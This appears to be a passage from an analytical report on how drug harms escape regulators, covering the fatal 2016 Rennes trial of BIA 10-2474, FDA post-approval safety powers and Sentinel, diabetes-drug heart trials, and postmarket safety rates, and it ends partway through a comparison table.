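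A drug's IC50 is the concentration that halves an enzyme's activity in a laboratory test, so a lower IC50 means a stronger drug. For BIA 10-2474 it was 1.1 micromoles per litre with rat FAAH and 1.7 with mouse FAAH. For Pfizer's inhibitor PF-04457845 it was 0.0072 with human FAAH, about 240 times lower than the mouse figure. The comparison is rough because the enzymes come from different species.

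Bial's drug was also much less selective than Pfizer's. It blocked other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, while Pfizer's drug did so at about 14,000 times. The occupancy formula from the TGN1412 case, with the IC50 in place of *K*d, also gives a rough estimate of how much of an enzyme a drug blocks. To block 99% of FAAH, the drug's concentration must be 99 times its IC50 for FAAH. The table shows how much of another enzyme the drug would block at that concentration and at ten times that concentration.

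| Drug concentration | Other enzyme blocked, ratio of 100 | Other enzyme blocked, ratio of 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to block 99% of FAAH | 50% | 0.7% |
| Ten times as much | 91% | 7% |

These percentages are only a guide, because FAAH inhibitors bond chemically with the enzyme and their effect builds up over time. But they show why a large dose is riskier with an unselective drug than with a selective one. Once FAAH is almost fully blocked, extra drug can hardly increase the intended effect and mostly affects other enzymes.

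Nobody knew which other enzymes the drug might affect. FAAH belongs to a family of about 300 enzymes called serine hydrolases, and Bial had tested its drug on only three others. ANSM's committee thought a broad screen for proteins the drug bound to would probably have been useful.

The drug was hard to control for two more reasons. Its dose-effect curve was unusually steep, so a small rise in concentration could take FAAH from unaffected to almost completely blocked. FAAH also had not fully recovered three days after a dose, even though almost no drug remained in the plasma.

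### What the reviewers had in 2015

Biotrial applied on 30 April 2015, and ANSM authorised the trial on 26 June. In between, the agency's reviewers asked for more information on several points, including impurities, the drug's binding to human FAAH, and its binding to other enzymes and receptors. Bial answered so quickly that d'Autume and Duhamel concluded it already had the data. They add that companies tend to send regulators only what the regulators ask for, to protect trade secrets and avoid delay. The reviewers were right to ask about selectivity, but Bial had not run the broad test that could have answered the question.

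The investigator's brochure, which Bial wrote, contained translation mistakes and transcription errors, especially in its tables and figures. ANSM's committee found two errors in a chart from a test in which researchers injected an irritant into the paws of mice and scored how much the mice licked them. In the laboratory's original report, gabapentin, an existing treatment for nerve pain, cut the score by 76%, and the highest dose of BIA 10-2474 cut it by 41%. In Bial's version, the gabapentin bar was missing and the axis showed seconds instead of scores. The committee describes the bar as deleted but does not accuse Bial of hiding it on purpose.

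Fewer than two of the brochure's 63 pages on laboratory and animal work dealt with whether the drug relieved pain. The tests were too few, and their doses too badly spaced, to establish an effective dose. An accurate chart would have shown reviewers that healthy people were going to take risks for a drug that looked weaker than one already on sale, though it would not have revealed a danger to the brain.

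Bial did not class the drug as high-risk under the 2007 European guideline, which regulators wrote after the TGN1412 disaster. It argued that related drugs had not proved especially toxic in people, that the target and mechanism raised no particular concern, and that the animal studies showed no warning signs. ANSM accepted this, and an internal review after the accident reached the same conclusion, as did the agency's expert committee. D'Autume and Duhamel did not find the drug clearly high-risk either, but they wanted an independent international panel to reconsider the question.

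The guideline's tests suited TGN1412 better than BIA 10-2474, which looked safer on them because of experience with earlier FAAH inhibitors. That experience mainly showed that blocking FAAH was safe, and it was little guide to the effects of a drug that also blocked other enzymes. The classification allowed Bial to base its doses on the NOAEL instead of the much lower MABEL, and to dose everyone in most groups at the same time.

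ANSM had decided to examine every Phase I trial in depth, whatever its risk class, but the protocol reviewer used an outdated form. d'Autume and Duhamel reproduce the current form in their volume of replies. Reviewers using it are supposed to check the interval between doses, within and between groups, and whether the monitoring suits the drug's effects, for example by including psychiatric examinations. Although the drug acts on the brain, Biotrial's protocol included no neuropsychological assessment apart from a questionnaire on cannabis-like effects early in the trial.

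The ethics committee in Brest noticed that the protocol required volunteers to test negative for drugs but excluded cannabis smokers only if they smoked about four times a week or more. Biotrial resolved the contradiction by deleting the exclusion. The committee also asked what volunteers would learn about the doses in the repeated-dose part. But neither the committee nor ANSM commented on how the companies planned to raise the dose.

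### Doses far above the useful range

Biotrial combined four studies in one protocol. One tested single doses, followed by one that tested repeated doses, while another gave a separate group the drug with and without food. The final part would have measured the drug's effects on the body in more detail, but the trial ended before that part began.

| Part of the trial | Doses | People who took the drug |
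|---|---|---|
| Single doses, July to October 2015 | 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 mg | 48 |
| With and without food, October to November 2015 | 40 mg, twice | 12 |
| Daily doses for ten days, from October 2015 | 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 mg | 30 |

In the first single-dose group, one person took the drug and another took a placebo a day before the other six. Every later group, including all the repeated-dose groups, took its doses together.

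The highest dose was 100 mg, 400 times the first. ANSM's committee worked out a similar maximum, 96 mg, from the animal studies. Its figure matches the 13-week rat study, in which the highest harmless dose was 10 mg/kg a day. Dividing by 6.2 to scale from rats to people gives 1.6 mg/kg, or about 97 mg for a 60 kg person. The rules allowed Bial to set its ceiling without the tenfold safety factor that applies to a starting dose.

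From the monkey studies, the committee calculated that 10 to 40 mg would completely inhibit FAAH in people. But in the volunteers, 0.25 mg blocked about half of the enzyme and 5 mg blocked almost all of it. The committee estimated that people were about ten times more sensitive than the animals. Volunteers given 50 mg were taking ten times the dose needed for the intended effect, and the companies planned to go to 100 mg.

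No reviewer could have known in June 2015 that 5 mg would completely inhibit FAAH in people, because the only data came from animals. Bial and Biotrial could have known it during the trial, and the committee thought they should then have reconsidered the remaining doses, as the developers of other FAAH inhibitors had done. The protocol based each dose increase on safety and the drug's concentration in the blood, so complete inhibition did not count as a reason to stop.

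The combined protocol also removed a checkpoint. If Bial had applied separately for the repeated-dose study, it would have had to show regulators the single-dose results first, as the statisticians Bird, Bailey and colleagues point out in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*. All four had served on the Royal Statistical Society's working party on TGN1412. They compared the protocol with what Biotrial did and found that ANSM had approved a protocol that set no repeated doses and did not mention 50 mg. The expert committee, however, lists six planned repeated doses, from 2.5 to 100 mg. Even if the companies had privately settled on those doses, the approved protocol did not bind them to any.

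### The step from 20 mg to 50 mg

The first four repeated doses doubled each time, from 2.5 to 20 mg. Another doubling would have made the next dose 40 mg, but Biotrial gave 50 mg. Bird and colleagues cite a French press report that the volunteer who died had told his partner the team chose 50 mg because it expected 40 mg to have too little effect. This account is second-hand, and neither official inquiry gives the companies' reasoning in full.

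ANSM's committee thought the steps should have become smaller as the doses rose, because a mistake at a high dose does more harm. It also found that the companies chose 50 mg and began giving it on 6 January before the laboratory had measured how much drug was in the blood of the 20 mg group, which had finished on 18 December. The latest results came from the 10 mg group, so the new daily dose was five times the last one for which the companies had measurements.

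Those missing results mattered because exposure to the drug was not proportional to the dose. Doubling a dose normally doubles the body's total exposure, but from about 20 mg a day, exposure rose faster than the dose, probably because the body could not clear the drug quickly enough. There was already a hint of this in the animal studies. In the committee's example, exposure per unit of dose roughly doubled between 0.1 and 1 mg/kg.

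Slow clearance is especially important when people take a drug every day, because some of yesterday's dose is still there when they take today's. If the half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of the drug, is *t* hours, the fraction left after a day is *r* = 2^(−24/*t*). Just after the fifth daily dose of 50 mg, the body contains

50 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + *r*⁴) mg

The results for three possible half-lives are:

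| Half-life | Drug in the body after the fifth dose |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 62 mg |
| 24 hours | 97 mg |
| 48 hours | 141 mg |

The highest single dose anyone had taken safely was 100 mg. Bird and colleagues argue that 50 mg a day was therefore hard to justify unless the half-life was no more than about a day. It had been about 10 hours in the group given a single 100 mg dose, which made 50 mg a day look safe. With that half-life, blood levels should have settled after two or three doses, but in some of the 50 mg group they were still rising at the fifth and sixth, so those people must have been clearing the drug more slowly. Biotrial also based its predictions on group averages, which hide the people who clear a drug slowest.

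### A rule that almost never stopped anything

The protocol barred the companies from raising the dose if four or more people in a group had the same severe reaction to the drug. Three other triggers, for abnormal laboratory results, vital signs and heart tracings, each required six cases, which was everyone in a group who received the drug.

Suppose a dose causes the same severe reaction in half the people who take it. The chance that at least four of six people will have that reaction is (15 + 6 + 1) ÷ 64, or 34%, so under this rule the companies could have raised the dose about two times out of three. If the rule had required them to stop after one such reaction, they would have missed the danger once in 64 trials.

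D'Autume and Duhamel list other gaps in the rule. It covered severe reactions, which prevent normal activities, but not serious ones, which put someone in hospital or threaten their life. It governed only the move to the next dose, so the protocol did not specify when staff should stop treating the current group. The protocol also did not specify when staff should find out who in a group was on placebo.

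Any such rule also depends on someone deciding whether the drug caused a reaction. Two volunteers in the 10 mg group each had two episodes of blurred vision. The safety committee, whose members came from Bial and Biotrial, decided that the drug was not responsible, and the trial went on to 20 mg. Nobody in the 20 mg group reported eye problems, which supports that decision. However, Bird and colleagues could not establish which blood results and reaction reports the committee had at each step.

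### 10 to 14 January 2016

On Sunday 10 January, the fifth day of dosing at 50 mg, one volunteer developed blurred vision and a severe headache. His speech became slurred and he had trouble coordinating his movements. Biotrial's doctors saw him four times that day and sent him to Rennes University Hospital in the evening. D'Autume and Duhamel had no major criticism of his care up to that point.

At about eight the next morning, Biotrial gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose. Five of them received the drug and two a placebo. The first man had been in hospital for more than ten hours, and his condition had worsened early that morning, but Biotrial's staff had not asked the hospital about him. He was in a coma by late morning. Biotrial and Bial suspended dosing that afternoon, and he died on 17 January.

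The sources disagree on whether Biotrial suspected the drug. ANSM's committee inferred that the firm had not thought a link possible, because it went ahead with the sixth dose. The inspectors found that Biotrial had recognised a possible link when it sent the man to hospital, and Bird and colleagues report that the duty doctor raised the question of a link in the referral letter, which was published in the French press. The inspectors' version is more convincing, and it makes the decision to continue dosing harder to defend.

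D'Autume and Duhamel found three major failings:

- Biotrial did not find out how the man was before it gave the others another dose.
- It did not tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask them whether they still wanted to take part, although the law required fresh consent after a serious event.
- Biotrial and Bial did not inform ANSM until Thursday 14 January, although the inspectors acknowledged that the reporting rules were vague.

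Nobody knows how much harm the sixth dose did. Stopping on Sunday evening might not have spared everyone, because the drug's effect lasted for days and, according to Bird and colleagues, another volunteer already had symptoms on the fifth day. But the volunteers received the sixth dose after the trial's first clear warning.

The sources also give two sets of dates for when the other five people went into hospital. The inspectors and one chapter of the expert committee's report give 13 to 15 January, while Bird and colleagues and another chapter of the report give 11 to 13 January. The later dates seem more likely because Duhamel, a doctor, read the hospital files, and the surviving patients' steroid treatment began only on the 13th. The inspectors also criticised Biotrial for not monitoring the other volunteers more closely after it stopped the drug, which would make little sense if most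 of them were already in hospital. The earlier dates may be when their symptoms began, since Kerbrat and colleagues (*The New England Journal of Medicine*, November 2016) placed the start of the illness on the fifth day of dosing.

### What the drug did to the brain

All five people who fell ill had headaches. Three had trouble with balance and coordination, three became drowsy or lost consciousness, and two had memory problems. Two of the survivors still had symptoms when they left hospital. Scans of four patients showed damage, including tiny bleeds, in matching places on both sides of the brain. The damage was mainly in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the pons, part of the brainstem. The sixth person had no symptoms.

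ANSM's committee thought an infection very unlikely, since it would have had to strike only the people on the drug. A shared genetic trait was also unlikely. About 38% of people carry the FAAH variation the committee considered, so the chance that all six would carry it is 0.38⁶, or about 3 in 1,000. The remaining explanation was the dose. The people in the 20 mg group had each taken 200 mg over ten days without harm, while the first man to fall ill had taken 250 mg in five days. The totals differ little, so the speed at which the drug built up probably mattered more.

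The committee did not believe that blocking FAAH had caused the damage, because volunteers whose FAAH was fully blocked for ten days at lower doses had stayed well. It suspected that the drug, which probably accumulated in the brain, had caused harm in another way. For example, the drug might have acted on other serine hydrolases, or the fragment that breaks off when it binds to FAAH might have attached itself to proteins in the brain.

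In a 2017 study in *Science*, van Esbroeck and colleagues tested the explanation involving other hydrolases. They used activity-based protein profiling, in which a chemical probe attaches to working enzymes. The probe cannot attach to an enzyme that a drug already occupies, so missing signals show which enzymes the drug has blocked. In human cells and tissue, BIA 10-2474 blocked several fat-processing enzymes that Pfizer's PF-04457845 did not. It also substantially altered the fats in cultured human nerve cells, while Pfizer's drug did not.

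This is good evidence that the drug hit other targets in human cells, but it does not prove that those targets caused the injuries. Researchers do not know how much of the drug reached the volunteers' brains, and nerve cells in a dish cannot reproduce symmetrical damage to the hippocampus and pons. The results also do not rule out that a fragment of the drug caused the injuries. The method was years old by 2015, however, and Bial could have commissioned such a screen before anyone took the drug. Its results might not have led ANSM to refuse the trial, but they would have been a strong reason to keep doses close to the 5 mg that blocked FAAH.

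A second group of experts later looked for similar damage in the other 84 people who had taken the drug, reviewing brain scans of 79 and neurologists' findings on 80 (ANSM, *Examen des données cliniques et d'imagerie cérébrale des volontaires sains*). About half the scans showed abnormalities, mostly small white spots, which is normal for healthy adults. None resembled the damage in the 50 mg group. One of the people who had reported blurred vision at 10 mg had had a small stroke in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, one to three months before his scan. He had taken the drug two months before the scan, so the timing fitted. But the experts thought a link very unlikely, because the damage looked different and blurred vision is not a usual symptom of that kind of stroke.

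### Did the animal studies contain a warning?

Bial had tested the drug in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, although regulators require only two species. After the death, people asked whether the company had run the extra studies because it was worried. Bial said a delay in starting the human trial had given it time for more work, and ANSM's committee found nothing to contradict that.

Some of the animal results look alarming now. Two mice and a rat on very high doses had brain damage, notably in the hippocampus. Some monkeys on 100 mg/kg a day had damaged nerve fibres in the lower brainstem, just below the pons. Bial's two pathologists used different terms for this damage, which made it hard to interpret. Staff put down several other monkeys that became too ill at high doses, and one died with no explanation in the file. Dogs developed lung damage, which Bial blamed on powder inhaled from the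 capsules, but most of the committee found that implausible.

The committee warned against reading too much into these findings. Toxicologists give animals very large doses, so almost any human injury will have some counterpart in the animal results if someone looks for it afterwards. The affected rodents had shown no neurological signs, and similar damage is fairly common in such studies. The human equivalent of the highest monkey dose was roughly 100 times the 50 mg that made the volunteers ill. The committee concluded that nothing in the animal results should have prevented testing in people. ANSM had announced a similar finding in February, in *Rennes clinical trial* (2016), after questions about the dogs' deaths.

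The committee's reasoning is sound for individual lesions but less convincing for the file as a whole. The experts also found that animals had tolerated the drug clearly less well than earlier FAAH inhibitors, and that other inhibitors had not caused such brain damage in rodents. Bial found that total exposure to the drug was similar in animals and people, except in monkeys, where it was about six times higher. The margin of safety was therefore thinner than the doses suggested. These findings did not predict a death, but together with the drug's poor selectivity they were a reason, visible at the time, to raise the dose slowly.

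According to leaks in the French press, one of ANSM's own reviewers had flagged lesions in the animals' nervous systems. If the reviewer did so before ANSM authorised the trial on 26 June 2015, the agency went ahead despite an internal warning. If the comment dates from after the accident, it is an example of the hindsight that the committee described. The inspectors' list of the questions ANSM sent during its review does not mention the nervous system, so if a reviewer was already concerned, ANSM does not seem to have asked Biotrial about it.

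### What the inspectors and the companies said

D'Autume and Duhamel did not fault the authorisation itself. The protocol broke no rule and resembled those of other first-in-human trials, but they concluded that it had not protected the volunteers enough. They regretted that neither ANSM nor the ethics committee had questioned the planned dose increases. They held both Bial and Biotrial responsible for choosing a 50 mg dose, which they judged not cautious enough, and for informing the agency late. They blamed Biotrial alone for giving the sixth dose and for failing to ask the volunteers for fresh consent.

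Biotrial rejected these findings. According to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*, Biotrial said that the inspectors had not given it a fair chance to respond and had tried to pressure it. The inspectors had also considered whether the hospital shared the blame for the lack of information on Monday morning, and decided that Biotrial was responsible for asking. Biotrial's complaint about procedure does not address the central point, that its staff could have telephoned the hospital before eight o'clock.

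Marisol Touraine, the health minister, presented the inspectors' report on 23 May 2016. She said that ANSM had followed the rules but that the rules needed to be stricter, as reported in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Après Rennes, Marisol Touraine renforce la sécurité des volontaires aux essais*. She gave Biotrial a month to produce an action plan or lose its authorisation to run Phase I trials. The government later told the Assemblée nationale that the inspectors had not thought the failings justified suspending the authorisation as a precaution. Prosecutors had opened a separate preliminary criminal inquiry in January.

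Outsiders had to piece much of this together from leaks. Biotrial's protocol became public on 22 January 2016, after *Le Figaro* obtained it. Eleven months after the death, Bial had still not published the investigator's brochure, according to Bird and colleagues. The expert committee called for a debate on opening up data from early trials but did not publish the blood results from the 10 and 20 mg groups, which an independent statistician would need to judge whether 50 mg was a reasonable next step.

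### The European guideline of 2017

The European Medicines Agency published draft guidance in November 2016, adopted the final version in July 2017 and put it into effect in February 2018. The 2007 guideline had focused on the first dose and on high-risk drugs. The revised version covers an entire early trial, including repeated doses and protocols that combine several studies, and its precautions apply whether or not the sponsor classes the drug as high-risk.

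Several of the changes correspond to what went wrong in Rennes. Sponsors should set a maximum dose in advance and justify giving healthy volunteers any dose above the range expected to produce the intended effect. Before raising the dose, they should review the drug's effects and blood levels in earlier groups. The protocol should also require them to stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug might have caused.

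This advice would have given Bial a reason to reconsider its plan once 5 mg of BIA 10-2474 had blocked almost all the FAAH. If the companies had gone on to 50 mg anyway, the rule on a single serious reaction should have prevented the sixth dose, since Biotrial had already recognised a possible link to the drug.

Bird and colleagues thought the draft was a great improvement but still too lenient on how long to wait between volunteers and between groups. They wanted some trials to start every new dose with several pairs of people, one on the drug and one on placebo, with at least a day between pairs. One day would not have been enough in Rennes, where the first symptoms came on the fifth day. To catch such a delayed reaction in a repeated-dose trial, the first pair would have to finish most of their course before anyone else began, which would make the trial much longer. Under the European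 guideline, sponsors propose an interval and regulators decide whether it is long enough.

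## What inquiries blamed, what regulators changed and how often harm is still missed

Two inquiries in 2006 examined how the FDA handled harm from drugs already on sale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in the spring, and the Institute of Medicine, an expert body the FDA had asked for an independent review, reported in September. Both found that the FDA lost much of its leverage once it approved a drug, and that the staff who looked for harm afterwards had no authority to decide what to do about it.

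### Safety staff who could only advise

The FDA's Office of New Drugs both approved drugs and decided whether to add warnings or seek a withdrawal later. The Office of Drug Safety, where David Graham worked, analysed reports of harm and advised. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), the safety office belonged to a branch of equal rank and was not formally subordinate, but it could not act on its own findings. It had 106 staff, compared with 715 in the Office of New Drugs, and had gone through eight directors in ten years.

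Some safety staff told GAO that their advice fell into a "black hole". Their managers could not list the office's 2004 recommendations because nobody had tracked them. In February 2004 the FDA did not let a safety scientist show outside advisers his analysis linking antidepressants to suicidal thoughts in children. The Office of New Drugs considered it too preliminary, though the office's director later told GAO that the restriction had been a mistake. In March 2004 safety staff recommended a boxed warning about skin reactions for valdecoxib, and the responsible division took about five months to agree.

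GAO studied only four drugs in depth, all with known safety problems, and cautioned against generalising from them. Staff in both offices said they agreed most of the time. One argument for letting the approving office decide is that its doctors know the disease and the alternative treatments and can weigh harm against benefit. But to act against a drug they approved, they must admit that it is worse than they thought. Senator Grassley suggested an independent safety office in 2004. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) proposed the milder remedy of having the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval.

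### Weak powers after approval

After approving a drug, the FDA could not order a new warning or restrict sales on its own authority, so it negotiated. It could threaten to withdraw the drug, but the Institute of Medicine thought this threat could "ring hollow" when patients needed the drug. Sponsors themselves withdrew all ten drugs that left the American market for safety reasons between 2000 and GAO's report.

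The FDA also could not require a sponsor to run a trial after approval, only ask for one, except in a few special cases such as drugs approved early for serious illnesses. GAO cites an estimate that sponsors completed 24% of the studies they owed between 1991 and 2003. In the FDA's 2005 count, sponsors had not started 65% of the studies they had promised. The FDA could hardly run the trials itself, since one long-term safety trial would cost $3 million to $7 million and the agency's yearly budget for outside safety research was about $1.1 million.

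The Institute of Medicine also blamed the FDA's funding and deadlines. Drug company fees paid for more than half the work of the agency's drug centre, and the goals attached to those fees rewarded speed. The industry's trade association replied that it would be wrong to call the system "seriously flawed", the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported. The Institute had not tried to establish whether there was a safety crisis, and it did not review in depth how individual drugs were handled.

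The FDA's weak powers help explain the 22-month delay in changing rofecoxib's label. They explain less about rosiglitazone, because the FDA did not need GSK's consent to tell doctors in 2006 that it was checking a possible heart risk.

### The 2007 law

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which the president signed on 27 September 2007. The act let the FDA require label changes and fine companies for certain violations, according to Mondaq's *The FDA Amendments Act of 2007*. It also let the agency require post-approval studies of a safety concern, a power GAO had asked Congress to consider granting.

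Under the act, the FDA must first decide whether reports of side effects and its own monitoring system are enough to investigate a risk. If they are not, it can require an observational study, which follows patients whom doctors are already treating. It can require a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough either.

The act set a timetable for label changes. The sponsor has 30 days to propose new wording or object, talks last up to 30 more days unless the FDA extends them, and the agency can then issue an order. The process should take about three months, compared with 22 months for rofecoxib.

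Changes inside the agency were less complete. According to GAO, the FDA built a system to track safety problems and gave the safety office a larger role in planning advisory meetings. But it dropped a draft policy on how to make major safety decisions, saying that its process had changed. The 2006 report had found that the FDA lacked criteria for choosing between a label change and a withdrawal, which a legal power to act does not provide.

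### Searching insurance and health records

The 2007 act also ordered the FDA to build a system to search for harm instead of waiting for doctors to report it. The system, called Sentinel, works mainly with insurance claims, which record the drugs patients received and the illnesses doctors treated. The insurers and health organisations keep their own records in a common format, so the FDA can run the same analysis on all of them without building a central file.

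In April 2024 Sentinel covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). At that scale, a drug as popular as rofecoxib would supply, within weeks, the thousands of patient-years needed to detect a doubling of a 0.5% risk.

Even in a large database, the groups being compared can differ in their underlying risk. Suppose 20% of the people taking a new drug already have heart disease, against 10% of those taking an older one, and that heart disease triples the risk of a heart attack. If neither drug has any effect on the heart, the relative risk will still be (0.8 + 0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 3), or 1.17, which is as large as the disputed effect of rosiglitazone in the 2020 reanalysis. Analysts can correct for heart disease that appears in insurance claims, but claims lack many clinical details,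 which is why the FDA has been linking them to medical records. A database like this could probably have revealed the heart risk of high-dose rofecoxib, but it would have had much more trouble settling the argument about rosiglitazone.

The FDA's recent use of Sentinel has been modest. From 2022 to 2024 it planned, at approval, to monitor 12 drugs, and for seven of them it was still checking whether enough people took the drug to study. It also used the system to examine 11 new safety signals. One concerned dangerously low blood sugar in children on beta-blockers, and the FDA changed those drugs' labels. Automated searches for unexpected harms produced two alerts, and the agency closed both after a first look. Sentinel's future form is uncertain. The FDA has proposed that its own staff take over the analyses from contractors, and in January 2026 it announced a stopgap contract to keep the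 current system running.

### Heart trials for diabetes drugs

In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance on new drugs for type 2 diabetes, as a direct response to the rosiglitazone dispute. Sponsors had to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, counted together, on their drug and on a control. What happened next depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk:

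- Above 1.8, the sponsor needed more evidence before approval.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the sponsor generally had to run a further trial to bring the limit below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the sponsor generally did not need another heart trial.

These limits determine how many events a sponsor must collect. With equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is about 2 ÷ √*E*, where *E* is the total number of events. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of meeting a limit *L*, the sponsor needs

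*E* = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln *L*)²

This gives about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 611 events take about 30,000 patient-years, or 10,000 patients for three years. The five trials behind rosiglitazone's approval had 2,760 patients. At a heart attack rate of 0.5%, they might have had about 14 heart attacks.

With 122 events and a limit of 1.8, a drug passes only if its estimated relative risk is below about 1.26, so the limit does not mean that the FDA would accept an 80% increase in risk. A drug that truly raised the risk by 20% would still pass about 61% of the time, compared with about 17% with 611 events and the limit of 1.3.

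The guidance changed what companies learned about their drugs. Most of the later trials found no increase in the combined outcome. In a 2013 trial of saxagliptin with about 16,500 patients, the combined outcome was equally common on the drug and on placebo, but 27% more patients on the drug were hospitalized for heart failure.

Other sponsors found benefits they had not been required to look for. In 2015 a trial of empagliflozin in about 7,000 people with diabetes and cardiovascular disease reported that 3.7% of those on the drug died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo. In a liraglutide trial reported a year later, 13.0% of people on the drug had the combined outcome, compared with 14.9% on placebo. The drugs' modest effects on blood sugar would not have predicted these benefits, so trials that measure only blood sugar can miss benefits to the heart as well as harms.

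In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement without the 1.8 and 1.3 limits, because the trials had not found an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes. Sponsors would need at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late trials, including minimum numbers of older patients and people with heart or kidney disease. With an equal control group and 2% of patients having an event each year, there would be about 160 events, enough to rule out an increase of roughly 36% if the drug were harmless. The new approach is cheaper than the 2008 guidance and still far stricter than the 1999 rules, but trials of that size could easily have missed both the heart failure on saxagliptin and the benefits of liraglutide.

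The FDA applied a different standard to drugs already on sale. In 2013 its third advisory panel on rosiglitazone indicated that withdrawing a diabetes drug would require a randomised trial showing heart risk, according to the Pink Sheet's *Avandia Review Endorsement Aided By Good Data, Cultural Shift On Safety*. An existing drug could therefore stay on sale with safety data too uncertain for a new drug to be approved.

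### How often harm emerges after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 32% had had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new or stronger boxed warning, or a formal FDA safety communication. Half of the first events came more than 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals (Medical Xpress, *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval*, 2017), so the 32% figure mostly reflects new information about drugs that stayed on sale.

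The figure depends heavily on what researchers count. A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and reports safety actions for 69%. Most of those were new warnings in the ordinary part of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Counting only withdrawals, boxed warnings and safety communications leaves at most 12 drugs, or 23%. The study does not update the 2017 figure for new drugs in general, because it covers only drugs approved early on limited evidence. *How safe are new drugs?* counted only withdrawals and found that 22 of 528 drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 (4.2%) had been withdrawn.

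The figure also depends on the regulator. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared four national agencies on the same 185 drugs. The French agency issued safety communications on 50 of them and the Spanish agency on 21. The drugs were equally dangerous in both countries, so the difference must come from how the agencies found, judged or announced problems. An agency that watches closely and warns early will therefore have a worse record on this measure than one that does neither.

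### How often first trials injure people

Serious harm in first trials is rare. Emanuel and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2015) examined 394 Phase I trials that Pfizer ran in healthy volunteers. The 11,028 people who took a drug had 34 serious adverse events (0.31%) and no deaths. The rate for first-in-human trials could be higher, because the figures come from one experienced company and Phase I includes later studies of drugs that people have already taken.

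With no deaths among 11,028 people, the 95% upper bound on the risk of death is about 1 in 3,700. That calculation treats each volunteer as a separate test, but people in the same trial take the same drug, and a dangerous one can injure all of them. None of the 394 trials ended in a death, so the upper bound per trial is about 1 in 130. Even a record this large cannot exclude a disaster in every few hundred trials. It is also weak evidence about unusual drugs such as TGN1412, because most of it comes from more familiar kinds.

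### What these rates can show about reviews

The Institute of Medicine rejected the idea that withdrawing a drug proves that approving it was a mistake. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, so some harms cannot show up until many more people take the drug. The rate of later safety events therefore measures how much remains unknown at approval, but not how much of that a careful reviewer could have known.

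Downing and colleagues found more safety events among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline, which could mean that reviewers rushed. But they found about half as many among drugs whose reviews took less than 200 days. Quick decisions may often have involved drugs with simple, convincing evidence, while difficult files ran up to the deadline. The association therefore does not show whether rushed reviews or harder cases explain the additional events.

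To judge the reviews themselves, someone would have to check whether the confidential files on drugs that later proved harmful already contained evidence of the harm. They would also need to examine the drugs that reviewers stopped, because a count of later harm leaves out those successes. The cohort studies do neither. Detailed reconstructions of single cases can reveal a misreading, but they cannot show how common misreadings are, because people choose those cases when something has gone wrong.

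### Faster authorisation in France

Regulators are also under pressure to decide more quickly. In November 2025 ANSM, the agency that had authorised the Rennes trial, announced a faster route for some trials run only in France. According to Hogan Lovells' *France introduces a "fast-track" scheme for the authorisation of certain clinical trials*, ANSM can authorise a trial in 14 days instead of the usual 31 if it has no questions, and the limit is 49 days instead of 106 if it does. The scheme was due to begin as a pilot in early 2026, and France presents it as a way to attract research.

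The law firm Hogan Lovells writes that any Phase I trial can qualify. ANSM's description is narrower and seems to require that an early trial also involve an innovative drug, a serious disease without treatment, or adolescents, so it is unclear whether a painkiller trial in healthy volunteers, like the one in Rennes, would be eligible. Sponsors must still meet the same scientific and ethical requirements, and ANSM says patient safety remains its priority.

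ANSM took 57 days to review BIA 10-2474 and still did not question the dose increases, so a longer review is not necessarily a better one. But 14 days leave little time to consult outside specialists, which the British inquiry into TGN1412 had recommended for high-risk drugs. Extending the deadline when the agency asks questions also gives sponsors a reason to hope for none, and gives reviewers under pressure a reason not to ask any.

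### The four cases compared

The table sorts the four cases by how the harm was missed: the evidence was not in the file, reviewers misread it, or the agency acted late. "Outside access" means independent researchers could have read the regulator's file at the time.

| Drug | What the regulator held | How the harm got past it | Who established the harm | Would outside access have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
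| Rofecoxib | At approval, a urine study suggesting a clotting risk and eight trials with few heart events; from June 2000, VIGOR | Evidence missing at approval; late action after VIGOR | Merck, in its placebo-controlled polyp trial, 2004 | Somewhat. VIGOR's main results were public by November 2000, but outsiders could have checked the heart attack count and the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials |
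| Rosiglitazone | At approval, short trials of blood sugar; from August 2006, GSK's pooled analysis | Evidence missing at approval; late action on the pooled analysis | GSK's trials for heart failure; nobody conclusively for heart attacks | Yes, for an earlier warning. It would not have settled the dispute |
| TGN1412 | Monkey results with raised cytokines, and a brochure that mentioned a cytokine storm | Mostly misreading of the risk; no informative test on human cells | The doctors treating the volunteers, within hours; British government scientists later explained it | Possibly, if a specialist had seen the dose and the ten-minute interval before the trial |
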